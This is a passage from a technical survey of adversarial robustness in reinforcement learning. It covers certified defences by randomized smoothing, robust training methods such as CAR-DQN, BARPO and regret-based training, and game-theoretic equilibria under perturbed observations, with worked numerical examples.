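Kumar and colleagues proved that the same formula holds anyway. Their attacker knows the true state and everything that has happened so far, including past noise, but not the noise about to be added. If $e_t$ is its change to the report at step $t$, it can divide a total budget $B$ between the steps as it likes:

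$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|e_t\|_2^2}\le B$$

The proof first shows that the attacker gains nothing by choosing at random. It then works backwards from the last step. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the worst-case probability depends on the length of the remaining shift but not on its direction. The proof can therefore move the remaining budget one step earlier without changing the bound, and repeat this until the whole budget is in one coordinate of the first report. The attacker then has nothing to adapt to, and the classical formula applies.

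As an example, give the sorting robot a sensor that reads −1 for a part on the left and +1 for a part on the right, and let it press according to the sign. With added noise of $\sigma=1$, it presses the correct button 84% of the time and gets at least 80 presses out of 100 right in about nine runs out of ten. If the attacker's total budget is half the noise scale, the certified probability of reaching 80 is

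$$\Phi(1.28-0.5)=\Phi(0.78)=0.78$$

(0.78 appears twice by coincidence.) An attacker who shifts every reading by 0.05 towards the wrong side uses exactly this budget, and the robot still reaches 80 in about 82% of runs. The certificate is therefore only a few percentage points below the robot's actual success rate against this attacker.

The added noise lowers the robot's performance, though. Without it, the attacker would need a shift of more than 1 to flip a single reading, so a budget of 0.5 would not be enough and the robot would get all 100 presses right. Less noise would be better here. With $\sigma=0.5$, the robot is right 98% of the time, and the certified probability of reaching 80 is above 0.99.

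The engineer also has to estimate $p$ from trial runs. If the robot reaches 80 in 90% of 10,000 runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 0.895, which gives a certified lower bound of 0.77. With only 100 runs, the figures would be 0.84 and 0.68.

To certify an average return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to many thresholds. In CartPole, the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. Its average return is therefore the sum of its probabilities of lasting at least 1 step, at least 2 steps, and so on up to 200. The certified return is the sum of the 200 certified probabilities.

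No better formula is possible without further assumptions, because for any $p$, Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the attacker reduces the probability to exactly the certified level.

### How CROP certifies actions

The action certificates in CROP are for policies like DQN, which choose the action with the highest estimated value. For each action, the robot averages the network's estimates over many noisy copies of the report. It then rescales the averages so that 0 is the lowest value the network gives and 1 the highest. If the best action has a rescaled average of $q_1$ and the runner-up has $q_2$, no change shorter than

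$$r=\frac\sigma2\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

can alter the choice. A change of length $\delta$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ by at most $\delta/\sigma$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$ by at most the same amount, so the two cannot meet until $\delta$ reaches $r$.

On the game Freeway, a policy trained with RADIAL had a certified radius of about 1.6 with $\sigma=1$, for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to changing every pixel in an 84 by 84 frame by about five brightness steps. In Pong, the radius rose as the ball flew towards the agent's paddle and fell sharply when the ball left the screen, so policies were hardest to mislead when a wrong move would have lost the point.

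The rescaling can make the certificate needlessly weak. Suppose a network's values range from 0 to 10. It values $l$ at 10 and $r$ at 9 for 97% of the noisy copies, and $l$ at 9 and $r$ at 10 for the rest. The averages are 9.97 and 9.03, which give a certified radius of $0.72\sigma$. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, instead count how often each action has the highest value, which gives shares of 0.97 and 0.03 and a radius of $1.88\sigma$.

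### How CROP certifies returns

Wu and colleagues give two useful ways to certify a return. One adds noise once per step, as Kumar and colleagues do, and bounds a percentile of the return. If the attacker can change each of $H$ reports by at most $\varepsilon$, the total change is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. The median return under attack is then at least the return at percentile

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\right)$$

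without an attack. For an episode of 500 steps, a budget of $\sigma/50$ per step certifies the 33rd percentile, but a budget of $\sigma/10$ certifies only about the first. Wu and colleagues say that their version does not cover attackers who adapt. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula for those attackers too, because it allows any division of the total budget.

The other method uses the action certificates to search through possible episodes. At each step, it lists every action that an attacker within the budget might cause, follows each one to the next state, and repeats. The lowest return at the end of any branch is a lower bound for every attacker, including one who adapts. These are some of the certified scores for the first 200 steps of Freeway:

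| Training method | Budget per step | Noise scale $\sigma$ | Certified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg with computed limits | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

More noise often helps against large budgets, but the last four rows show that it can also lower the certified score.

Wu and colleagues then attacked the same policies with a gradient search. Over a wide range of budgets, the score under attack equalled the certified score. The true worst-case score can't be below the certified score or above the score under attack, so where the two are equal, it is known exactly. Some policies had the same score under attack but very different certified scores, so the scores under attack alone did not distinguish them.

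The search needs a deterministic environment and covers only one starting state. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially, and some searches took four or five days. In CartPole, it covered only ten steps. The guarantee is also statistical, because the robot estimates the averages from random samples. If each certificate is 95% reliable and the search relies on 14 of them, the chance that all of them hold is about 49%. Wu and colleagues expect the number of certificates to be small in practice, because real attackers can often alter only a few reports.

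### Certified returns beside attacked returns

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on CartPole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. They used 10,000 episodes for each certificate. In CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed minimum return was higher than the return of an ordinary policy under attack with the same total budget.

The smoothed policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

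The certificate was no longer useful in a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. The formula has to hold even in environments where one false report reduces every later reward, but in Pong a lost point barely affects the next one. To do the same damage in each round, an attacker needs a total budget $B$ that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The policy cannot tolerate a matching increase in the noise $\sigma$, so $B/\sigma$ keeps growing.

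*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return directly instead of adding up thresholds. It uses convex optimisation to find the lowest average return over all distributions of episodes that are within a certain distance of the unattacked one, where the distance depends on the attack budget. Its certified returns on CartPole and Freeway were higher than those of Kumar and colleagues, especially for large budgets on Freeway. The gain must come from better use of the sampled episodes and thresholds, because the older formula is already exact when the whole distribution of returns is known. In the worst case, the return depends only on the first noise value, and the attack then reaches the bound for every threshold at once. *ReCePS* also covers attackers who replace a limited number of actions.

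### Smoothing can hide a policy's weaknesses

Certificates are often much lower than the returns measured under attack, and it is tempting to trust the higher figure. Sun and colleagues found that this can be a serious mistake. They trained smoothed DQN policies with an extra network that removes some of the added noise. They then compared a standard gradient attack with one designed for smoothed policies, both with a budget of 0.05 per pixel:

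| Game | No attack | Standard attack | Attack designed for smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

The standard attack reduced performance by an average of 23.6%, and the new one by 61.8%. The standard attack computes its changes for the report without noise, but the policy only receives a noisy one. The new attack adds noise of the same scale before it computes the gradient. The policy had seemed almost immune on Freeway only because the standard attack was computed for the wrong input.

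Each certificate holds for all attacks within its budget, so the finding does not undermine the certificates. It also does not settle the question Kumar and colleagues left open, since their attack already averaged over 128 noise samples. The new attack made no significant difference for smoothed PPO policies.

Sun and colleagues also found that, when not attacked, earlier smoothed policies had much lower returns than unsmoothed ones, and that they were hardly more robust under attack. A policy with a certificate can therefore be a worse choice than one without. Sun and colleagues blame the poor results on adding noise only after training, although Kumar and colleagues had also added it during training.

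### Certificates for risk-sensitive returns

A high average return can hide occasional disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* certifies a measure that penalises variation. If $G$ is the total return of an episode, the measure is

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta G}\right]\approx\mathbb E[G]+\frac\beta2\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

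where a negative $\beta$ means aversion to risk and the approximation holds for small $\beta$. With $\beta=-0.2$, a return that is equally likely to be 0 or 10 counts as 2.8, while a certain return of 5 counts as 5.

The method extends ReCePS, and its proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first report. The experiments limit either the sum of the absolute changes or the square root of the sum of their squares. Under both limits, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends the guarantee to attackers who also change later reports. The paper allows other norms too, and under some of them an attacker can do more damage by spreading the budget over many steps. For those norms, the proof covers only attackers who change the first report and no others.

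The experiments used three environments: CartPole, a simulated lunar lander and a machine that wears out. Policies trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher certified returns than policies trained for the average return, even when the certificate was for the average return. Too much risk aversion lowered the certified return again.

In the machine example, repair costs 2 and failure costs 5. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so an error in the reported wear changes its action less often. An extremely risk-averse policy repairs machines that are still in good condition, which wastes money whether or not anyone is attacking.

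The benefit was greatest at large budgets, where certificates are also hardest to estimate. In the lunar lander, the noise scale was 0.05 and the budgets ranged from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.2, only about 3 in 100,000 unattacked episodes have a return below the certified median, so even a sample of 10,000 episodes would usually contain none of them.

### Where the guarantee stops

A smoothing certificate applies only to the policy run with added noise. CROP's averaged policy avoids most of the randomness, but in the experiments it used 10,000 noisy copies per decision. Each decision took 2 to 9 seconds on the computers Wu and colleagues used, which is far too slow to balance a pole.

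The certificate also holds only for the environment in which the engineer collected the episodes.

Changing the norm can make a useful certificate worthless. Most of the attacks on Atari policies limit the change to each pixel, while the smoothing formula limits the $\ell_2$ norm of all the changes together. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one brightness step (1/255) gives a norm of 0.33, which grows to 5.2 over 250 frames. To keep $B/\sigma$ at 1, an engineer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 5.2 to pixels that range only from 0 to 1, which would make the game unreadable to any policy.

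A certificate can also be strong because the policy is poor. The sorting robot that always presses $l$ has an unlimited certified radius at every step, since no report can change its action. Ranking by certified radius alone would place it above every robot that bases its action on the part's position.

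## Whether robustness must cost ordinary performance

In the sorting example, as the robot follows its reports less often, it loses a point of nominal return for each point it gains in worst-case return. This continues until it is choosing by coin toss, which earns 5 with or without an attacker. Researchers disagree about whether real tasks are like this. One side cites a 2020 theorem by Zhang and colleagues that, in some problems, no memoryless policy is best against the attacker from every starting state. Most later methods accordingly treat robustness and ordinary performance as competing goals and let the engineer set the weight between them.

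Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that in nearly all complex tasks a best robust policy exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. If they are right, robustness need not reduce ordinary performance.

### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

Their argument depends on a restriction on the attacker. Let $Q^*$ be the Q-function of the ordinary optimal policy. For each true state, they keep only the permitted reports that have the same best action:

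$$B^*(s)=\{\hat s\in B(s):\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\}$$

The 2024 paper assumes that $B^*(s)=B(s)$ in every state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a new problem, the intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the attacker may send only reports from $B^*(s)$.

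In this problem, the ordinary optimal policy takes the best action for the reported state, which is also the best action for the true state. The attacker therefore cannot lower its return. No other policy can do better under attack, because the attacker can always report the truth, and no policy has a higher return than the ordinary optimal policy when the reports are true.

The result follows almost directly from the restriction, so its importance depends on how many attacks the restriction rules out. In the sorting example, it rules out all of them, because the best button is $l$ for a part on the left and $r$ for a part on the right. This means $B^*(L)=\{L\}$ and $B^*(R)=\{R\}$, so the attacker can only report the true state. The theorem correctly gives a value of 10 from both starts, but only because there is no attack. The two sides have proved compatible theorems about different attackers,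 and they disagree about which attacker better describes real tasks.

### How rare the exceptions are

The restriction rules out much less when the state is continuous and the budget is small. Suppose the part is at a new random position on a 100 cm rail at each step, and the attacker can shift the reported position by up to 1 cm. The robot should press $l$ if the part is left of the centre and $r$ if it is right. The attacker can make the wrong button look right only when the part is within 1 cm of the centre, which happens 2% of the time. A robot that acts on the reported position therefore has a nominal return of 10 and a worst-case return of 9.8.

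More generally, Li and colleagues prove that every exceptional state is within $\varepsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps. They estimate that exceptional states make up roughly $\varepsilon^d$ of a $d$-dimensional state space. This estimate is probably too low for most tasks, because the states where the best action changes usually form a boundary rather than a few isolated points. For example, if a line divides a unit square in half and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the states within $\varepsilon$ of the line make up 2% of the area, whereas $\varepsilon^d$ is 0.01%.

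For images, even a small attack budget can affect a large share of frames. The input in the Atari experiments has 28,224 brightness values. If these were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the best action depended on whether their average was above one half, an attacker who could change each value by 1/255 could change which action appears best in about 98% of frames. Real games depend on where objects are, which such small changes rarely alter, but an engineer has to check this for each task.

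The cost of an exception matters as well as its frequency. Suppose an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the state changes the value of any action by at most $L\varepsilon$. A false report can then reverse the order of two actions only if their values differ by at most $2L\varepsilon$. The ordinary optimal policy therefore loses at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

over the whole future, even if the attacker may send any report in $B(s)$. When values change smoothly, mistakes near a tie are cheap. They are expensive where values jump, as at the centre of the rail, where a wrong press costs the whole reward.

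Some realistic errors change the best action. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an altered road sign that shows a different speed limit. The paper includes this change in the perturbation set because a car may have no way to detect it. Li and colleagues would exclude it because the car should drive at a different speed under the altered limit.

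### Average error and largest error

Even if the ordinary optimal policy is usually robust, policies trained to approximate it are easy to attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error. DQN is trained to minimize the average error of its value estimates, whereas robustness requires the largest error to be small.

In the rail example, the matching button is worth 10 and the other is worth 9. Suppose a network estimates these values correctly except in strips 0.1 mm wide, one in each centimetre of the rail, where it swaps them. The strips cover 1% of the rail, so the robot earns 0.99 per step with correct reports, and the average error is 0.01. But every position has a strip within 1 cm on the same side of the centre, so the attacker can always report a position inside a strip, and the robot then earns nothing.

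If the largest error were below 0.5, the network could not swap the two values anywhere, and the attacker could succeed only near the centre. Li and colleagues prove that the same contrast occurs in their own continuous problem, for the average error and other measures that average over states.

Training cannot measure the distance to $Q^*$ directly, because $Q^*$ is unknown. It measures how far the network is from satisfying the Bellman equation. If $\mathcal TQ$ is the right-hand side of that equation, then

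$$\max_{s,a}|Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}|\mathcal TQ(s,a)-Q(s,a)|$$

If $\gamma=0.9$ and the largest mismatch is below 0.05, every value is within 0.5 of the truth. Li and colleagues prove that a small average mismatch does not guarantee this in general. They show that a network with a small average error can be completely vulnerable, but not that ordinary training fails for this reason.

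### Training on the largest error

Nobody can compute the largest error over all states, so the method of Li and colleagues, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), approximates it from batches of experience. For each sample $i$, it looks for the permitted report with the largest mismatch:

$$m_i=\max_{x\in B(s_i)}\left|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_i',a')-Q(x,a_i)\right|$$

Here $s_i'$ is the next state and $\bar Q$ is an older copy of the network. The loss is a weighted average of the $m_i$, with weights proportional to $e^{m_i/\lambda}$. A small $\lambda$ puts almost all the weight on the worst sample, and a very large one weights all samples equally.

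These are scores on four Atari games under a gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 1/255:

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average error | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27 | 0 |
| Worst report for each sample, equal weights | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316 | 36,760 |
| CAR-DQN with $\lambda=1$ | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,357 | 48,230 |

The middle row shows that most of the improvement between the first and last rows comes from searching for the worst report near each state. Li and colleagues present the difference as confirmation of their theory, but SA-Reg and RADIAL also do this search. Giving more weight to samples with large errors adds a smaller improvement, and too much weight hurts performance. When training used only the worst sample in each batch, the RoadRunner score fell to 24,540.

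Without an attack, CAR-DQN scored 49,500 on RoadRunner, and its scores on the other three games were almost the same as under attack. This supports the claim that a policy can be made robust at this budget with little loss of ordinary performance. But the attack worked frame by frame, and attackers that learned to plan ahead did much more damage to other methods' policies on BankHeist.

### The trade-off that appears in training

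Several of the same researchers then tested whether training actually finds a policy that is both optimal and robust. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, published in December 2025, they compared PPO with ARPO (adversarially robust policy optimization), which trains the robot against the strongest attacker it can find at every update. Each table cell gives the score with correct reports, followed by the lowest score under six kinds of attack. BARPO is the paper's remedy. The CAR-PPO scores come from the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, which used the same attacks and budgets.

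| Robot | PPO | ARPO | BARPO | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 3,711 / 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,755 / 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,053 / 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

ARPO's policy for Ant loses only 4% of its score under attack, but without an attack it scores less than a third of what PPO does. The pattern is the same but milder for the other robots.

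This trade-off comes at least partly from the training method. BARPO and CAR-PPO did better than ARPO on every robot, both with correct reports and under attack. ARPO therefore missed policies that were better in both conditions, and its low nominal scores did not come with the best available protection.

The paper attributes this failure to strong attackers creating poor stopping points for gradient training. A strong attacker barely lowers the score of a robust policy but greatly lowers that of a fragile one, so the policies between two robust ones can score much worse under attack than either. Suppose a slow shuffle scores 1,700 with or without an attack, and a fast, steady run scores 5,000 without an attack and 3,000 with one. The gaits in between score 3,000 without an attack but only 500 with one. Ordinary training can improve steadily from the shuffle to the run, but training against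 the strongest attacker stops at the shuffle because every small change lowers the score under attack.

In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor stopping point of this kind. The explanation fits the results for the simulated robots, but nobody can map all the stopping points of a large network to confirm it.

### BARPO: a weaker attacker in training

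BARPO (bilevel ARPO) replaces the strongest attacker with one that changes the robot's action probabilities as much as possible, whether or not the change is harmful:

$$\nu(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the relative entropy. The robot learns to earn a high return while this attacker supplies its reports. Because the attacker doesn't directly minimize the return, the return under attack should drop less between one good policy and another. The full method also adds the ordinary PPO objective to the training loss.

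Using only the weaker attacker raised ARPO's nominal scores by 75% to 156%, and its worst scores under attack by 4% to 209%. Adding the ordinary objective brought back some of the trade-off. On Walker2d, it raised the nominal score from about 4,300 to 4,732 but lowered the worst score under attack from about 3,500 to 2,699. On Ant, it improved both scores.

The paper's main comparison leaves out CAR-PPO, which had higher worst scores under attack than BARPO on all four robots. But CAR-PPO was sensitive to its settings. On Walker2d, its worst score was 4,303 with $\lambda=100$, but 1,098 with $\lambda=10$ and 1,362 with $\lambda=1{,}000$. Its policies for Hopper and Ant still lost 55% and 38% of their scores under attack. Either training has not yet found the ordinary optimal policy on those robots, or that policy is not robust at these attack budgets.

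### Low regret instead of a high worst case

Other researchers think the worst case is the wrong thing to optimise. In the sorting example, following the reports beats tossing a coin whenever fewer than half of them are flipped, yet the coin always ranks higher under the worst-case criterion.

Belaire and colleagues train for low regret, which they define as the value a policy would have if its reports were true, minus its value under attack. This compares the policy with itself, not with a better alternative. Since regret is hard to compute, they minimise an approximation that adds up the possible loss of reward at each step:

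$$\delta^\pi(x)=R(x,\pi(x))-\min_{s\in B(x)}R(s,\pi(x))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\delta^\pi(x')\big]$$

Here $x$ is the report and $x'$ is the next one. In the sorting example, $\delta^\pi$ is 10 for following the reports, 5 for tossing a coin and 0 for pressing the opposite side. The last robot has the lowest score because it would earn nothing even if the report were true, so a false report cannot reduce its reward. Minimising $\delta^\pi$ alone would therefore choose a robot that earns 0 with correct reports. One of their methods, RAD-DRN, avoids this problem by maximising the value minus $\beta$ times $\delta^\pi$. When $\beta$ is below 1, following the reports maximises this objective.

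This approach works well when the robot can avoid states in which a mistake would do serious harm. For example, a car that keeps its distance from others can take a wrong action without crashing. In one test on a simulated highway, all the policies scored about 22 without an attack. Attacks changed the action of a RADIAL policy in only 5% of attempts, but its score fell to 4.2. They changed the action of one of the regret-trained policies in 60% of attempts, and it still scored 20.1.

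The protection still reduces ordinary performance. On HalfCheetah, the regret-trained version of PPO scored 4,426 with correct reports, compared with 5,566 for ordinary PPO. The regret-trained version scored 4,240 under an attack that maximises the change in the action, but Belaire and colleagues did not test it on HalfCheetah against an attacker that learns to plan ahead. The follow-up, *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, includes such an attacker in its tests, and its method also maximises the expected return.

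### Choosing between policies during use

A robot that can learn how well it is doing need not commit to one policy in advance. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train a small pool of policies and let the robot choose one at the start of each episode, based on its earlier scores. They measure regret against the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu_t)-J(\pi_t,\nu_t)\big]$$

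Here $J$ is the return of an episode, $\nu_t$ is the attacker in episode $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the policy that the robot chose.

Suppose the sorting robot learns its total reward after each episode of 100 steps. Its pool contains one policy that follows the reports and one that reverses them. The robot soon settles on following if the reports are usually correct, or on reversing if they are usually flipped. Either way, it earns close to 1 per step, twice the reward guaranteed by the coin.

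For a pool of $K$ policies and episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode, measured against the best policy in the pool, is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}$$

For the sorting robot, it takes about 550 episodes to bring this below 10% of the maximum return. The bound holds even if the attacker changes between episodes.

The pool must also contain a good response to every attacker, which can be impossible in practice. Liu and colleagues describe a problem with only two states and two actions in which any pool of fewer than $2^H$ policies, about a million for 20-step episodes, falls short of the best response to some attacker by at least 0.25. They also prove that no method can guarantee low regret against all possible policies within a reasonable number of episodes. Their proof requires an attacker that can make one state look like another with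 very different rewards and dynamics, so the result may not apply to small sensor errors. As in the argument of Li and colleagues, the difficulty comes from reports that change what the robot should do.

Liu and colleagues keep the pool small by leaving out every dominated policy, meaning one for which some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. During training, they repeatedly search for a new policy and an attacker against which it does better than the current pool. On the simulated robots, a pool of three policies was enough to beat the competing methods under the strongest attack. With five policies, the Ant robot scored 5,769 without an attack and 4,312 under the strongest one, compared with 5,596 and 3,164 for WocaR-RL.

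The robot needed up to 800 episodes to identify the best policy for an unknown attacker. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real walking robot might fall hundreds of times before it found that policy. Training also took about twice as long as it did for competing methods. The approach doesn't work for a robot whose rewards stay hidden, as they do in the original sorting example.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

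*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* keeps a single policy but limits the attacks in training by how much reward they leave within reach. Let $Q_{\text{nom}}$ be the best value the robot can achieve from a state and action without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best it can achieve under the strongest attack. An attack is acceptable if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

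$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{nom}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

where the engineer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the sorting example, the best returns are 10 without an attack and 5 under the strongest one, so $\alpha=0.6$ requires a return of 8 to stay achievable. If the attacker flips reports at random, it may flip up to 20% of them, and a memoryless robot still does best to follow the reports.

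The paper uses the example of a narrow bridge to explain why the limit on the attacker's strength should depend on the state. If the robot can easily take another route, it learns to do so from attacks near the bridge. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, an attack that hides the robot's position while it crosses makes the task impossible, and the robot learns nothing useful. The attacker should therefore be weaker on the bridge than on open ground.

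The choice of $\alpha$ also determines when training gives up ordinary performance for safety. Roughly, training favours a safer action if its gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss without an attack. With $\alpha=0.6$, a detour that loses 10 points in ordinary conditions has to gain more than 15 in the worst case.

A network estimates the return for different attack sizes, and training uses these estimates to adjust the attacks. Starting from a trained SAC policy for HalfCheetah, this method with $\alpha=0.6$ gave higher scores than training with attacks of a fixed or random size, both without an attack and at every attack size tested. Policies trained at one fixed size did well mainly at that size. The evidence is thin because it comes from one simulated robot with three training runs per setting, and the attacks were computed from gradients rather than by an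 adversary trained to plan ahead.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could measure how often a permitted report changes the best action in the states that a robot visits, and how much that change reduces the return. In a small problem with known dynamics, a planner can compute $Q^*$ exactly and count the states where the best action changes. It can also search for the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve and compare it with the ordinary optimum. If the two are close for realistic budgets, Li and colleagues are right about those tasks.

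For large tasks, stronger tests would help. The CAR-PPO and BARPO scores are the lowest across six kinds of attack. Andam and colleagues instead tested policies against a large population of attackers, for a more reliable assessment. If CAR-PPO kept its score of 4,860 on HalfCheetah against such a population, robustness would require almost no loss of ordinary performance on that robot. A much lower score would be harder to interpret, because training might have missed a policy that performs well both with and without attacks.

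Those who reject the worst case as a target also need to know how often attacks happen. On Ant, ARPO has a higher average score than PPO only if at least 44% of episodes are under attack. For BARPO and CAR-PPO, the threshold is between 5% and 6%. In the same tests, the SA-Reg penalty scored 5,367 with correct reports and 2,355 under the worst attack, so adding it raises the average score once about one episode in 400 is under attack. These figures assume that every attacked episode gets the worst attack found for that policy. If real attacks are weaker, they usually have to be more frequent for protection to raise the average score.

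## Whether memory helps against an attacker

Most of the policies compared so far are memoryless. McMahan, Wu and colleagues note in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that such policies are common because they are easier to store and deploy. They are also easier to analyse, since an attacker of a fixed memoryless policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process. But a memoryless robot cannot notice when consecutive reports contradict each other, so an attacker can send it a different false report at every step.

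### What past reports can add

Memory is useless in the sorting example if the attacker may send either report at every step. The attacker can always send "L", and a long list of identical reports contains no more information than one. Memory can help only if the past includes something the attacker could not fake.

Suppose every second reading reaches the robot over a protected line, and the robot knows which readings those are. On the protected steps, it presses the reported side and is always right. On the other steps, a memoryless robot can't guarantee being right more than half the time. A robot with memory ignores the unprotected reading and presses the side reported on the previous, protected step, which is right 90% of the time. It guarantees an average reward of 0.95 per step, compared with 0.75 for the memoryless robot.

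Zhang and colleagues showed that memory helps in the small grid world where an attacker kept the robot from its goal. They held that attacker fixed, which turns the robot's task into a partially observable Markov decision process, and ran a standard planner on it. The planner found a policy with only eight internal memory states that earned almost the full reward, though the attacker had no chance to adapt to it.

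In their 2021 experiments on four simulated robots, networks with memory also did better. When both were trained with ATLA, a recurrent network outperformed an ordinary one under attack on every robot. The gain of 315 points on HalfCheetah is small, though, compared with the standard deviation between episodes, which was at least 1,488 for both networks.

Memory did much less for robots that had not trained under attack. With plain PPO, the recurrent network raised the lowest score from 636 to 784 on Hopper and from 1,086 to 1,259 on Walker2d, but lowered it from −660 to −886 on HalfCheetah. A robot apparently has to train against false reports to learn what to remember about them. These scores don't include the stronger PA-AD attack, which broke even ATLA's best recurrent policy on Ant.

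### The attacker can remember too

When the robot has memory, the effect of a false report depends on what the robot has already received, so the attacker's best reply generally needs memory too. McMahan and colleagues show that the attacker still faces an ordinary Markov decision process if its state includes the robot's history. The computation needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the size of the robot's policy, written out as a list of histories and actions, but that list can be very long. With two possible reports, there are 4,096 sequences of reports after 12 steps and about a million after 20.

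The robot's problem is harder because it has to choose a policy before it knows which attacker it will face. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard, and remains so when neither side may use memory. The difficulty comes from false reports of the state. If the robot sees the true state and the attacker can alter only that state, the actions or the rewards, a planner can usually find the best defence in polynomial time.

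A robot can sometimes avoid an attack by taking a different route. McMahan and colleagues tested a robot that crosses a grid with patches of lava, where an attacker could interfere only in two corners. False reports in those corners lowered the return of the ordinary optimal policy from 3 to −100. A robot that planned for the attack walked between the two corners and still earned 3, so it didn't need to work out which reports were false.

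### Equilibria for a known starting distribution

In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) study the full game, in which both sides may use everything they have seen. They first assume that both sides know how likely each starting state is. Under this assumption, they prove that a policy with the highest possible worst-case return exists, and that such policies are exactly the robot's equilibrium strategies.

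For a game with a fixed number of steps, the proof is classical. Each side has finitely many deterministic plans, so von Neumann's minimax theorem gives an equilibrium in random mixtures of plans. Because both sides remember everything, each can replace its mixture with a random choice at every step. For an endless game, the proof takes the limit of longer and longer games, which works because discounting makes the distant future negligible. The theorem implies that the robot loses nothing if the attacker learns its policy in advance, as long as its random draws stay secret.

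In the sorting example, suppose both sides know that the part starts on the left. The robot always presses $l$ and the attacker always reports "L". The robot earns 6.79, which the attacker cannot lower and the robot cannot raise.

If the robot doesn't know how likely each starting state is, there may be no policy that is best from all of them. Zhang and colleagues proved this for memoryless policies in 2020 but left open whether it also holds for policies with memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that it does.

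The sorting example shows why. The best guarantee is 6.79 from either start, but the robot has to press $l$ first to earn it from the left and $r$ first to earn it from the right. An attacker who always reports "L" sends identical reports from both starts. At each step, the robot's chance of a correct press after a left start and its chance after a right start therefore add up to 1, whatever it remembers. Its returns from the two starts then add up to 10, but a policy that was best from both would need a total of 13.57.

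Kaplowitz and colleagues' proof extends the three-state example from 2020. A robot with memory can wait for a run of identical reports before it tries to escape the bad state, but the attacker can send the same run when the robot is in a good state.

### A game in which only one player sees the state

To compute equilibria, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the problem into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. One player sees the true state and everything that has happened, while the other sees only its own actions and the reports. Solvers for such games already exist, but they expect both players to move at the same time. Here the attacker sends a report first and the robot responds. The conversion therefore splits each step in two:

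1. The attacker chooses a report from $B(s)$. The robot has only a dummy action, which does nothing.
2. The robot chooses its real action, and the attacker has only a dummy action. The reward and the next state follow as usual.

Since there are now twice as many steps, each one discounts by $\sqrt\gamma$, and the reward in the second half is $R/\sqrt\gamma$. The reward for original step $t$ then counts for

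$$(\sqrt\gamma)^{2t+1}\,\frac{R}{\sqrt\gamma}=\gamma^tR$$

exactly as before. Every pair of strategies in one game has a counterpart in the other with the same return, so an approximate equilibrium of the new game is also one of the original.

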